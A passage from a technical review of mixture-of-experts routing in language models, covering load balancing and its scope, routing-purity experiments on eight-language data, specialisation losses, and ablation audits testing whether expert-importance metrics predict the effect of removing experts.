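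The result can fail when scores are large. Suppose expert 1's score exceeds expert 2's by 20, 5, −5 and −5 for four tokens. Expert 1's average probability is 0.502, so the penalty is nearly zero, but its average lead is 3.75, so the shared component still favours it. Real training must also keep the model's predictions accurate, so Wang and colleagues expect routers to weaken the shared direction rather than ignore it.

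They found signs of this in gpt-oss-20b, whose developers used a balancing penalty. The hidden states of tokens in the same passage grew more alike with depth, but after layer 11 the router's scores did not. The router responded less to the strongest shared direction than to the next two. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, also trained with a penalty, showed a similar pattern.

The pattern was absent in Trinity Mini and Moonlight, which balance their experts without a penalty. This fits the proposition, but these two models were also trained with a different optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. Moonlight has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so architecture can't explain the difference between them, but the optimiser, the balancing method or both could. In Trinity Mini, the hidden states did not grow more alike with depth, so the router had less to suppress.

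A model that balances its experts with a bias need not suppress the shared direction. In the two-token example, adding a bias of 0.2 to expert 2's score cancels the advantage that μ gives to expert 1. This has the same effect on the choices as changing expert 2's router row, but the router's weights can stay as they are.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the second proposition may also explain why balancing over small batches reduces specialisation, because the shared direction changes from one batch to the next.

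### The same token in different contexts

A token's hidden state depends on the words before it as well as on the token itself, so its routing does too. Wang and colleagues put the word "apple" into an everyday text and a programming text and recorded which experts gpt-oss-20b selected for it. The selections were very similar in the first layer and diverged in later ones. A six-token sentence in everyday and medical contexts gave a similar result. An earlier study found that routing in OpenMoE depended on the token and hardly at all on context. Wang and colleagues attribute that finding to insufficient training.

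Ye and colleagues followed 500 colons through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Colons that introduce a type in Python code, introduce a list or explanation, or separate hours from minutes took visibly different routes. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "bank" in "The central bank" shared only 14% to 33% of their experts, depending on the layer. This result comes from a single pair of phrases, without a comparison between two uses of "bank" that both refer to a river bank. Olson and colleagues included such same-meaning comparisons in their tests and found that meaning made a much smaller difference.

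Word order also affects the scores. When Wang and colleagues shuffled and reversed 16 passages, the router's highest probability was lower on average than for the original text. They attribute this to the hidden states of scrambled text being less aligned with the directions to which the router is most sensitive. The first proposition is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because weaker alignment lowers the maximum possible score difference without necessarily reducing the actual differences. Whatever the cause, score metrics depend on how ordinary the text is, as well as on the types of word in it.

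### Where the router's input comes from

The hidden state is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. In *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this to split each router score into parts. They multiply a router row by each component of the sum separately, and the results add up to the raw score. Models rescale the hidden state before it reaches the router, and Li and colleagues apply the same scaling factor to every component.

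Suppose the state (2, 1, 0) is the sum of three components, and ignore the rescaling:

| Component | Vector | Contribution to scores | Variance across experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial vector for the token | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Attention layers | (−0.2, 0.2, 0) | (−0.2, 0.2) | 0.04 |
| Earlier expert layers | (1.2, −0.2, 0) | (1.2, −0.2) | 0.49 |
| Total | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1) | 0.25 |

Li and colleagues measure influence by the variance in the last column. The token's initial vector adds the same amount to both scores, so it has no influence. Without the earlier expert layers, the scores would be (0.8, 1.2) and the router would choose expert 2 instead of expert 1.

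The variances of the components' contributions don't add up to the variance of the total, because contributions can reinforce or cancel each other. For example, two components that contribute (5, 0) and (−5, 0) each have a high variance but together have no effect. A high variance therefore shows that a component pushes the router in some direction, but it takes an experiment to find out whether removing the push changes the router's choice.

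Li and colleagues analysed OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral, using the first 32 tokens of thousands of web texts. The initial vector had a strong influence in the first two expert layers, but its influence fell rapidly after that. This helps explain why "apple" is routed to the same experts in the first layer but not in later ones. Beyond the first few layers, the outputs of earlier expert layers usually had more influence than those of attention layers.

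A few experts affected later routing much more than the others. In OLMoE, Li and colleagues removed each layer 1 expert's contribution to later router scores, one expert at a time, and measured how far the top eight experts moved in the rankings. Removing expert 9's contribution moved them much more than removing any other expert's in all three later layers tested. Across the experts in layer 1, the rank correlation between variance and the size of the movement was 0.58 to 0.71, so variance is a reasonable guide to an expert's influence but can't replace the removal experiment.

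Expert 9 also affects routing through another expert. When Li and colleagues replaced expert 9's output with zeros, expert 14 in layer 4 lost its influence too. They conclude that expert 9 activates expert 14 and that the two then jointly shape routing in later layers. An apparent specialisation in layer 10 may therefore depend on what an expert did in layer 1.

### Three patterns that are hard to interpret

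If routing follows hidden states and similar texts have similar hidden states, we might expect two solutions to the same problem to use the same experts. Wang and colleagues tested this with solutions to 30 questions from the 2025 HMMT mathematics competition. The solutions came from 60 models, mostly reasoning models, with four attempts per question. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the selections. They then compared these sets with the Jaccard index and averaged the results over three sparse models.

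Solutions to the same question by different models had an expert overlap of about 60%, as when two sets of 40 experts have 30 in common. This was about the same as for one model's solutions to different questions, and well below the overlap between one model's repeated attempts at the same question. This gap appeared in every layer.

The figure is hard to judge alone because the overlap expected by chance depends on the size of the sets. If a layer used all its experts equally, a set covering 80% of selections would contain about 80% of the experts, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 67%. If half of the experts accounted for 80% of selections, chance overlap would be about 33%. The comparison between conditions is more informative, and it indicates that which model wrote a solution affects expert usage about as much as the question does. The abstract describes the overlap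 as "no higher than between entirely different questions", but the solutions to those different questions were written by the same model, and a shared writing style may have raised their overlap.

The experts a model uses while reading a prompt can be a poor guide to the ones it uses in its answer. Wang and colleagues gave Ling-mini, a sparse model trained to follow instructions, three kinds of paired prompts. The pairs asked for explanations of different concepts in the same style, explanations of the same concept in plain and in mathematical language, or solutions to competition problems in different languages. Each pair had nearly identical expert usage while the model read the prompts. Once it began to write, usage stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and the prompts gave no indication of which pairs would diverge. The experiment included too few pairs to estimate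 how often this happens.

Wang and colleagues compared how gpt-oss-20b routed a 411-token question from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, and a 2,500-token encyclopedia passage about the history of Wimbledon. In its last layers, the model used nearly the same experts equally often for both texts. The two patterns of expert use diverged as the model generated an answer to the question.

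To find out how general this was, they wrote one paragraph, identified the 12 of 32 experts that the model used most for it in each of the last layers, and deleted the other 20. When they deleted experts only in the last two layers, the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts the text) rose by less than 10% on prompts about four different topics. When they added answers to the prompts, the loss rose substantially, whether the answers came from gpt-oss-20b or another source. The deleted experts therefore mattered much more for the answers than for the prompts.

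Wang and colleagues suggest that the late layers prepare the model's output more than they represent its input. Whatever the question, the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b opens with a fixed marker, often followed by the words "We need to". The late hidden states may converge on this opening, which would lead the router to select the same experts. Wang and colleagues found that removing the chat template, the fixed text that marks a conversation's structure, reduced the effect, which supports this explanation. They found no comparable effect in ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, which follows instructions but does not produce a separate chain of reasoning.

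This explanation works best for the end of the prompt, where the model is about to start writing. It is less clear why it should apply to tokens throughout a long passage about Wimbledon. Wang and colleagues also produced a weaker form of the effect in other models by repeating the input up to 12 times. The repetition strengthened the direction shared by the hidden states and made expert usage for unrelated texts more alike. They propose that the "standing committees" reported by Wang, Xu and colleagues may also reflect information shared by all the inputs, such as a common format.

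### The effect on routing metrics

A routing metric can change even if the expert does not. In the table of components, removing the output of the earlier layers would send the token to expert 2. If this happened to many tokens, expert 1's purity and its divergence from the overall mix of text would change, although its weights and router row stayed the same. Likewise, two models may differ in purity because they represent domains differently, even if their experts compute the same thing.

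The choice of text has an equally large effect. In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, there is almost no domain isolation on prompts and considerably more on answers. A useful report of any routing metric therefore specifies the source of the text, whether the tokens come from prompts or answers, and their positions.

Experts can still differ in their effect on the model's predictions. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) changed the choice of experts directly by adding a large bias to one expert's raw score in each of 16 middle layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. They promoted the experts to which the router most often sends Chinese words about religion, then gave the model 60 neutral English prompts, such as "Let me tell you about". The probability of English religious words was 7.1 times as high as when they promoted random experts (0.0083 compared with 0.0012), but the text the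 model wrote hardly changed.

The bias doesn't change the hidden state in the first of these layers, so any immediate difference comes from the experts. In later layers, the hidden state contains the output of the promoted experts, so the experiment measures the combined effect. The bias also gave the promoted expert a weight of about 0.96, compared with about 0.42 for a top expert in normal use. At 0.42, the religion experts still raised the probability to 3.45 times its normal level, but the confidence interval was wide (1.44 to 9.82). The increase on a second list of religious words was not statistically significant. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, there was no effect. Of the nine topics that Athmaram and colleagues tried, religion and money responded strongly, law responded weakly, and the other six did not respond reliably.

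## Training experiments that raise a metric on purpose

The routing in a finished model reflects the text, the hidden states and the balancing method. A training experiment can separate these influences because the researcher chooses the data and changes one part of the training at a time. A researcher who knows in advance how the data should be divided can also compare a metric with the right answer. Training several versions of a model shows whether a version with a higher metric value predicts text better.

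### A data mix with known domains

Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) built the data for *MoE Routing Testbed* from equal amounts of Wikipedia text in German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. They chose languages with different scripts so that most tokens show which language they come from. Their basic model has one layer with 32 experts, four of them active, so each language can have four experts of its own.

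Digits, punctuation and many names appear in all eight languages. To find these generic tokens, Falke and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the language of each token without seeing its neighbours, because the surrounding words can reveal the language of even a comma. The classifier was 79% accurate. They count a token as domain-specific if the classifier identified its language correctly and with high confidence, and as generic otherwise.

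They then built a reference router that sends each domain-specific token to the four experts reserved for its language by setting the scores of the other 28 experts to minus infinity. Generic tokens can go to any expert. The model predicted text worse than models with ordinary learned routing when the reference router treated every token as domain-specific, but better than with any learned router they tested when it treated about half the tokens that way. Dividing the work by language therefore helps this small model, but only for tokens that clearly belong to one language.

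Their main metric, routing purity, is the average over experts of the purity defined earlier:

Routing purity = (1/E) Σ over experts of (largest share of the expert's tokens that comes from one language)

For experts A to D in the earlier example, purity would be (0.70 + 0.25 + 0.45 + 0.58)/4, or about 0.50. Falke and colleagues compute purity on domain-specific tokens only, so an expert for punctuation does not lower the score. With eight languages, an expert's largest share can't be below 1/8, so the lowest possible purity is 0.125, not the 1/E (1/32 here) that they give.

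In this setup, a router can reach a purity of 1 on domain-specific tokens only by dividing the experts as the reference router does, with four for each language, although it may match groups to languages differently. Each token goes to four experts, and at a purity of 1 no expert serves two languages. The eight languages therefore need at least 32 experts, and there are only 32, so each language has exactly four.

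A second metric, expert utilisation, caps each expert's share of the load at 1/E, where E is the number of experts, and adds up the capped shares. If four experts have shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, utilisation is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.1, or 0.8. Perfectly even use gives 1.

### Balancing method and balancing scope

Falke and colleagues trained 98 versions of the model, each on about 10.5 billion tokens. They varied the balancing method, its strength, and its scope, which is the number of text sequences over which the method is meant to equalise the load. Both metrics settled within the first 25% to 30% of training.

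| Method | How it balances | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load-balancing penalty | Adds a term for uneven use to the loss | Weaker penalties gave higher purity and lower utilisation |
| Expert bias | Raises or lowers each expert's score before selection | Close to the penalty at its best strength |
| Sinkhorn routing | Rescales the table of scores until loads are about equal | Close to the penalty at its best strength |
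| Balanced assignment | Gives every expert exactly the same number of tokens | Highest utilisation |

The differences between methods were small compared with the effect of scope. With a scope of one sequence, any gain in purity came with lower utilisation. With wider scopes, up to all 64 sequences in a batch, models could achieve both high purity and high utilisation.

Balancing within each sequence lowers purity because each training sequence in the experiment contains text from only one language. If a method balances every Korean sequence perfectly, each of the 32 experts receives 1/32 of the Korean tokens. The same is true of the other seven languages, so every expert receives an equal mix and purity falls to about 1/8. Balancing over a batch with equal amounts of all eight languages does not have this effect, because four experts can receive all the Korean tokens while another four receive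 all the Thai.

*Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had drawn attention to the role of scope. According to Falke and colleagues, the paper noted that many public training frameworks balance by default over the tokens on a single device. In large training runs this is often just one sequence, which makes it hard for experts to specialise by domain. The paper also found that expert bias, which its developers had presented as better than the penalty, performed only about as well when both used the same scope. The experiments with the eight languages confirm this with much less compute. The argument about shared directions in the previous section may also help explain the effect of small batches, but the arithmetic above does not depend on it.

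Limiting how many tokens an expert may process can cancel the benefit of a wider balancing scope. Some training systems drop the tokens above the limit, so no expert in the layer processes them. When Falke and colleagues imposed such limits, the highest purity fell, and the best predictions came from models with strong balancing over a small scope. Only those models stayed within the limits without dropping many tokens.

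Purity also varied with depth. Every version of the eight-layer model had low purity in the first expert layer, while purity in the last was higher than in any of the single-layer models. A single purity value for a deep model would hide this difference.

### Purity and the quality of predictions

Falke and colleagues changed the balancing and measured purity afterwards, rather than training any model to maximise it. They could therefore test whether purity goes together with better predictions. Across the 98 versions, those with higher values on a combination of purity and utilisation usually predicted held-out text in the eight languages better (the rank correlation with the loss was −0.80).

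Falke and colleagues then trained the same 98 configurations on Dolma3, an ordinary mix of training data for language models. The correlation between the combined metric, still measured on the eight languages, and the loss on Dolma3 was only −0.28. They conclude that the loss on ordinary data is too noisy in small models to show which routing is better. The correlation could also be weak because separating languages by script matters less for a mix of web pages, papers and code.

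An experiment with a larger model partly supports their view. They trained a 9.6-billion-parameter model on two trillion tokens of Dolma3, with balancing scopes of 4, 16 and 64 sequences. Utilisation was about 0.96 in every case, but the wider scopes gave lower losses, especially on mathematical text and scientific papers. This fits the idea that wider balancing lets experts specialise, but the experiment didn't measure specialisation, because purity requires known domains, which Dolma3 lacks.

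### Four other changes to training

Other researchers have tried to produce specialised experts more directly. Guo and colleagues added one loss that penalises similar expert outputs and another that penalises router scores that vary too little. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) adds a specialisation loss within each layer and a coupling loss between neighbouring layers. Hussamuddin and Fayyaz changed what the experts and router receive as input. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* compares two kinds of router.

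| Change | Difference in metrics | Difference in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality and variance losses | Expert Overlap up to 45% lower, variance of router scores more than 150% higher | Average accuracy 4.4 to 8.1 points higher after fine-tuning |
| Specialisation and coupling losses | Less similar activations, lower routing entropy | Perplexity 0.7% to 2.1% lower, average accuracy 3.8 to 4.6 points higher after fine-tuning |
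| Attention between text, speech and movement | Effective number of experts 3.25 instead of 1.88 | Accuracy 67.8% instead of 66.5%, a difference that could be chance |
| Cosine router instead of linear router | Vocabulary entropy 0.330 instead of 0.366, mutual information 0.515 instead of 0.512 | Perplexity 12.57 instead of 12.45 |

The first two changes seem to improve both the metrics and the model. The last two move a metric with no clear benefit.

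### Orthogonality and variance losses

The section on router scores describes Guo and colleagues' variance loss. For each pair of experts that run for the same token, their orthogonality loss projects one expert's output onto the other's and adds the squared length of that projection to the loss.

For the toy outputs (1, 3) and (2, −1), the projection of the first onto the second has a squared length of 0.2, and the projection of the second onto the first has a squared length of 0.1, which add up to 0.3. Halving both outputs cuts the total to 0.075 without changing the angle between them. A model can therefore reduce this loss by making its outputs smaller as well as by making them more distinct, though the main loss limits shrinking that harms predictions.

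Guo and colleagues tested the losses by fine-tuning three existing models of about 16 billion parameters each, which means training them further on narrower data. They fine-tuned each model separately for each of 11 benchmarks, using 6,000 examples each time. They argue that balancing does the most harm during fine-tuning, because a set of maths problems, for example, contains a narrow range of tokens that the penalty still spreads over all the experts.

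The paper uses Expert Overlap to measure specialisation, with lower values being better. With both losses, the score fell below 0.3. However, it is unclear exactly what the score measures. The paper's opening figure presents overlap as different experts receiving the same kinds of tokens, while its results section treats the score as a measure of how orthogonal the experts are. As the sections on routing and outputs explained, experts can differ in one of these respects without differing in the other.

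The most informative result comes from using the losses one at a time. Adding the variance loss to the balancing penalty reduced Expert Overlap, even though the variance loss acts only on the router. This reduction is better evidence that the experts really changed than a rise in score variance would be, because the variance loss doesn't directly reward low overlap.

The table shows accuracy gains over fine-tuning with the standard balancing penalty. The average gains over the best of the four existing methods for each model are smaller, between 3.1 and 4.3 points. Models fine-tuned with no extra losses did better than models fine-tuned with the penalty alone, so some of the improvement may come from counteracting the penalty.

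Hu and colleagues tested the same pair of losses and found much less benefit. In the two models that both studies used, DeepSeekMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the losses raised average accuracy by 0.9 and 0.8 points, where Guo and colleagues had found gains of 8.1 and 5.0. The studies used different benchmarks and training data, so their results aren't directly comparable. Hu and colleagues also describe the variance loss as acting on raw router scores, whereas Guo and colleagues apply it to the weights after selection.

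When Hu and colleagues trained models from scratch, the orthogonality and variance losses made perplexity worse in all 12 comparisons, by 1.5% to 3.3%. This doesn't contradict the results of Guo and colleagues, who designed the losses for fine-tuning, but it means that pushing experts apart and making routing more decisive doesn't improve a model in every setting.

### Losses within and between layers

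Hu and colleagues' specialisation loss compares experts' activations, the values of an expert's hidden units just before its last weight matrix turns them into an output. For every pair of experts active on the same token, they square the cosine similarity between the two experts' activations and add the result to the loss.

The justification for this choice is a short proof about training. For a single token, the update to an expert's last matrix is the product of two vectors, the expert's activations and the direction in which the layer's output should change. The second vector is the same for all active experts, so the cosine between two experts' updates equals the cosine between their activations, and experts with orthogonal activations receive orthogonal updates. This equality holds for a single token, but real updates sum over many tokens.

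If two experts have the same activations for a token, a single expert could replace both on that token. But two experts can also be interchangeable when their activations differ, for the same reason that made comparisons of weights unreliable. Suppose one expert has activations of (1, 0), and another has the same two hidden units in the opposite order, so its activations are (0, 1). If the columns of the second expert's last matrix are also in the opposite order, it returns the same output as the first. The loss is zero for this pair even though the experts are duplicates.

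The coupling loss is meant to make tokens follow consistent paths, such as expert 3 in one layer and then expert 5 in the next. For a given token, it multiplies the probability of each expert in one layer by the probabilities of its k strongest partners in the next layer, and rewards a large total:

R = −Σ over layers Σ over experts e Σ over e's k partners v of (sₑ × sᵥ)

Here sₑ is the probability of expert e in one layer and sᵥ is the probability of expert v in the next. For a single token, every expert e has the same k strongest partners, namely the k experts with the highest probabilities in the next layer. Since the probabilities sₑ also add up to 1, the formula as printed reduces to the total probability of the top k experts in each layer after the first.

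For example, let the probabilities be (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) in one layer and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) in the next, with k = 1. The total is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5, the highest probability in the second layer. Changing the first layer's probabilities would not change this total. The loss rewards confident routing in each layer but has no term for whether tokens repeat the same path, though consistent paths may still emerge as a side effect. Because the loss trains almost directly for lower routing entropy, a drop in entropy is weak evidence that the experts have become more specialised.

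The improvements in performance are more persuasive. Hu and colleagues trained models of three sizes with two designs, and the new losses lowered perplexity in every comparison. One medium-sized model trained with these losses had a perplexity of 12.13 with six active experts, slightly better than the 12.15 of a model trained without them that used ten. They also fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B on 38 billion tokens. Its score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, rose from 92.07% to 95.73%, a difference of six problems.

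Better predictions don't necessarily come from specialisation, though. Hu and colleagues tested the router z-loss, a common penalty on large raw scores meant to keep training stable. In the smallest model of the ordinary design, z-loss alone reduced perplexity from 14.01 to 13.80, nearly as much as the two new losses, which reduced it to 13.75. In the two larger models with shared experts, z-loss alone did slightly better than the new losses. The largest improvement the paper highlights, about 2.7%, compares a model trained with all three losses to one trained with none of them.

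In fine-tuning, by contrast, z-loss lowered the scores of all three models on all eight benchmarks, while the new losses raised nearly all of them. A general stabilising effect like that of z-loss can't easily explain those gains.

### More experts in use, same accuracy

Hussamuddin and Fayyaz studied a model that recognises emotions from text, speech and recorded movement. It has seven experts, and the router gives weight to all of them on every input, so it is not sparse in the usual sense. They left out load balancing to see what the router would do without it.

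In the basic version, the model takes a weighted average of the three types of input before the router and the experts process it. In the attention version, each type of input first draws on the other two through attention. The effective number of experts averaged 1.88 in the basic version and 3.25 with attention. In one pair of trained models, the basic version relied on the same expert for three of the four emotions, while the attention version spread the four emotions over three experts.

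The second version's average accuracy was only 1.3 points higher than the basic version's over six runs, although by the usual reading of these metrics it had repaired a failing router. The 95% confidence interval runs from −4.7 to 7.3, so a benefit of a few points is still possible. The routing figures come from only three runs of each version, but the basic run with the most concentrated routing, the extreme case described earlier, had the highest accuracy of all the basic runs.

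Hussamuddin and Fayyaz suggest that the experts had not learned complementary functions, so spreading inputs over more of them only split a small training set of 3,838 recordings into smaller parts. The added attention changed the input to both the router and the experts, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of using more experts. But it does show that routing can start to vary with emotion without a detectable improvement in recognising emotions.

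### Metrics that favour different routers

The models in the comparison of cosine and linear routers also differed in their training schedules. Some began with one active expert per token and others with two, and all switched to four in the third epoch (pass through the data).

| Active experts at the start | Router | Vocabulary entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cosine | 0.330 | 12.57 |
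| 1 | Linear | 0.366 | 12.45 |
| 2 | Cosine | 0.384 | 12.52 |
| 2 | Linear | 0.416 | 12.57 |

Starting with one active expert lowered vocabulary entropy by about 0.05, more than changing the router did. But the models with the lowest and highest entropy had the same perplexity, so models whose experts had a narrower vocabulary did not consistently predict better or worse.

*Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* also reports "internal cohesion", the average cosine between vectors that a separate language model produces for an expert's 20 most typical tokens. With one active expert at the start, cohesion was 0.250 for the linear router and 0.232 for the cosine router. The linear router thus does better on cohesion, the cosine router does better on vocabulary entropy, and the two are almost equal on mutual information.

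Across 2,041 experts, the correlation between cohesion and coherence ratings from three language models was between −0.05 and −0.14, so experts with higher cohesion received, if anything, slightly lower ratings. Vocabulary entropy predicted the ratings better, with correlations between −0.13 and −0.35, but even the strongest accounts for only about 12% of the variation in ratings. Training a model to maximise cohesion would therefore be a poor way to make its experts more coherent as judged by these language models.

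### Routers that do not learn

All the models in the table of four changes have learned routers. A model whose router assigns tokens by a fixed arbitrary rule would be a useful control, because if it scores well on a metric, a high score on that metric can't be evidence that a router has learned something. Hu and colleagues mention two methods from 2021 that could serve as controls, Hash Layers and THOR, which balance experts through fixed or random routing.

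Hash routing would be especially informative for the eight-language data. If the rule assigned each vocabulary item to four experts at random, vocabulary specialisation would be perfect, as in any hash-routed layer, but each expert would receive items from all eight languages, so purity would probably be only slightly above 1/8. Comparing hash routing with learned routing would also show how much learned routing improves predictions over an arbitrary division of the vocabulary. DeepSeek uses hash routing in three layers of a very large model, which suggests that this improvement may depend on a layer's depth.

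The reference router is a control at the other end of the scale, with a purity of 1 by construction. Its low loss shows what a correct division can achieve. Without an arbitrary router for comparison, it's hard to say how much of the benefit of learned routing comes from the particular division it finds.

### Metrics as training targets

A metric is evidence for a property only if models without the property usually score worse. Suppose 80% of models with distinct experts have low overlap scores, compared with 20% of models with redundant experts. A low score then multiplies the odds that the experts are distinct by four. If researchers train both kinds of model to lower the score, perhaps 98% of models with distinct experts and 90% of models with redundant experts will have low scores. A low score then multiplies the odds by only 1.09.

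A model could lower each of the losses above without becoming more specialised. Shrinking the experts' outputs could lower the orthogonality loss, rearranging hidden units could lower the specialisation loss, and raising the router's confidence could lower the coupling loss. None of the experiments shows that this happened, but a better score may have an explanation other than specialisation. This is a greater concern when the model was trained to improve that score.

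Training for a metric may produce the property the metric is meant to measure. Better performance is some independent evidence that it has, because shrinking outputs or rearranging hidden units would not by itself make a model better at maths problems. Higher accuracy shows that the training change was useful in that setting, but not why, as the z-loss results illustrate. It is even weaker evidence of interpretability, because an expert could improve predictions by handling a set of tokens that nobody can describe.

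The reference router comes closest to combining performance with interpretability. For about half the tokens, a description such as "runs for Korean" predicts exactly when the model uses an expert. But Falke and colleagues built in that description by reserving the expert for Korean. It also applies to all four Korean experts, so it can't explain what each one does differently.

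## Experiments that remove experts

A metric calculated while a model runs normally is only an observation. To find out whether an expert is important, a researcher has to disable it, run the model again and compare the predictions. This is called an ablation.

### Two ways to remove an expert

The smallest ablation disables one expert for one token in one layer. Its effect is the change in the loss, which for a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If removing an expert lowers this probability from 0.5 to 0.4, the loss rises by 0.22 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

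The result also depends on what takes the expert's place. In the toy layer with rescaled weights, expert 1 returns (1, 3) with a weight of 0.731 and expert 2 returns (2, −1) with a weight of 0.269, so the output is (1.27, 1.92). Replacing expert 1's output with zeros leaves (0.54, −0.27). If the researcher instead stops the router from choosing expert 1, expert 3 runs and returns (2, 6), and the output becomes (2.00, 0.88). The first method moves the output by 2.31 and the second by 1.27, because the outputs of experts 1 and 3 point in the same direction. Zeroing measures what an expert contributes, while the change after replacement also depends on how well the next-ranked expert can substitute for it.

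In 2024, Dai and colleagues used replacement to compare two models that had the same loss, 1.808, on a large text collection. One was a DeepSeekMoE model with 63 routed experts, seven of them active. The other used an earlier design, GShard, with 16 larger experts, two of them active. For each token, the researchers blocked some of the experts with the highest router probabilities and let the router choose from the rest. The loss rose more in DeepSeekMoE, which they took as a sign that its experts were less redundant.

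The test is evidence that DeepSeekMoE's experts are harder to replace, but not that they divide the work in a meaningful way. Even if a hash function assigned tokens to experts arbitrarily, each expert would learn to process its own tokens, and the other experts might process them poorly.

Dai and colleagues also disabled the shared expert and ran one more routed expert instead, which raised the loss from 1.808 to 2.414. They concluded that the shared expert holds essential knowledge that the routed experts lack. Some of the increase may instead have occurred because the routed experts had never worked without the shared expert during training.

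### An audit of four metrics

Pruning means permanently deleting parts of a model, usually to save memory. Many pruning methods rank experts by an observed statistic and delete the lowest-ranked ones. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese tested whether such rankings predict the effects of ablation. They define a metric as valid at the token level if, among the experts active for a token, a higher value predicts a larger rise in loss when the expert is removed.

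The researchers tested four metrics: how often an expert runs, the size of its activations (activation norm), its average router weight when active, and the standard deviation of its activations. They tested five layers in each of three models, OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. For every combination of metric, layer and model, they sampled 200 token positions from Wikipedia articles. At each position they zeroed the active expert with the highest metric value, recorded the change in loss, and then did the same for the expert with the lowest value.

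Engmann and colleagues report the difference between the two changes as Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. If the differences follow a bell curve, a d of 0.23 means that the higher-ranked expert matters more for about 59% of tokens. With 20 combinations per model, some would look significant by chance, so they required a p-value below 0.0025 (0.05/20) and agreement from the Wilcoxon test, which uses ranks and is less sensitive to extreme values.

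None of the 60 combinations passed.

| Metric | Lowest d | Highest d | Average d | Positive results out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use rate | −0.131 | 0.163 | 0.03 | 10 |
| Activation norm | −0.095 | 0.157 | 0.06 | 14 |
| Average router weight | −0.095 | 0.129 | 0.01 | 8 |
| Activation standard deviation | −0.098 | 0.222 | 0.06 | 12 |

Engmann and colleagues describe the signs as inconsistent across layers, as they would be if there were no effect. That description fits the average router weight, but activation norm had a positive result in 14 of 15 cases. Activation norm may have a real but weak effect, though with an average d of 0.06, it would identify the more important expert for only about 53% of tokens.

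The 95% confidence intervals extend about 0.14 on either side of each estimate, so the audit can't rule out small effects. With 200 tokens, the corrected t-test would detect a true effect of d = 0.2 only about 40% of the time.

As a control, the paper ranked the experts by the router's weight for the token being tested. This ranking passed the corrected t-test only in OLMoE's last layer, with a d of 0.231 and an interval from 0.09 to 0.37. The paper argues that the control rules out low statistical power as the reason for the other results. But the control's Wilcoxon p-value in that layer was 0.019, above its corrected threshold of 0.01. Activation standard deviation had a nearly equal effect in Qwen's last layer (d = 0.222), which the paper dismissed as noise because the Wilcoxon p-value was 0.036. The contrast between the control and the four metrics is therefore less clear than the paper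 suggests.

The definition of validity also differs from what pruning requires. Suppose removing expert A raises the loss by 0.01 on each of 1,000 tokens, and removing expert B raises it by 0.05 on each of ten. Removing B does more damage per token, but removing A does 20 times as much damage in total. Ranking experts by use rate would correctly place A above B for pruning, but the ranking would fail the audit's test on a token that activates both.

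The audit tests whether these metrics predict importance, not whether anyone can interpret the experts. It doesn't include purity, router score variance or output similarity, so it doesn't show whether those metrics predict importance.

### Redundancy in OLMoE

Engmann and colleagues then removed several experts at once from six of OLMoE's layers, one layer at a time. They started with the highest-weighted expert and continued until only one of the eight active experts was left.

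| Layer | Average rise in loss, one expert removed | Two removed | Four removed | Seven removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.051 | 0.068 |
| 7 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.054 | 0.070 |
| 9 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.073 | 0.083 |
| 15 (last) | 0.082 | 0.155 | 0.290 | 0.431 |

In the tested layers from 0 to 9, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the loss by at most 0.083 nats (about 9% higher perplexity). In layer 15, it raised the loss by 0.431 nats (about 54% higher perplexity). The experiment did not cover layers 10 to 14, so it is unclear where between layers 9 and 15 the damage starts to grow.

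This redundancy can make very different pruning rules look equally good. If removing even the highest-weighted expert from layer 0 raises the loss by only 0.009 nats on average, a clever rule can do little better than a random one. Engmann and colleagues conclude that pruning methods succeed in such models because most choices are nearly harmless, rather than because the metrics identify dispensable experts. But small increases may add up when a method prunes every layer. If 15 layers each added 0.05 nats, perplexity would roughly double.

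The averages also hide large differences between tokens. With seven experts removed, the median rise in loss was below 0.02 nats in every tested layer, including the last. But for the worst-affected 5% of tokens in layer 15, the loss rose by at least 2.63 nats, so the probability of the correct token fell to at most about a fourteenth of its original value.

Loss may rise only slightly when experts are removed because they contribute little, not necessarily because they duplicate one another. In OLMoE, zeroing one expert moved the hidden state about 41 times as far in the last layer as in the first, so part of the difference between layers could come from the size of the outputs. Output size can't fully explain this difference, because the movement grew by a similar factor in Qwen1.5-MoE without the same concentration of important experts in the last layer.

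### Single experts and groups

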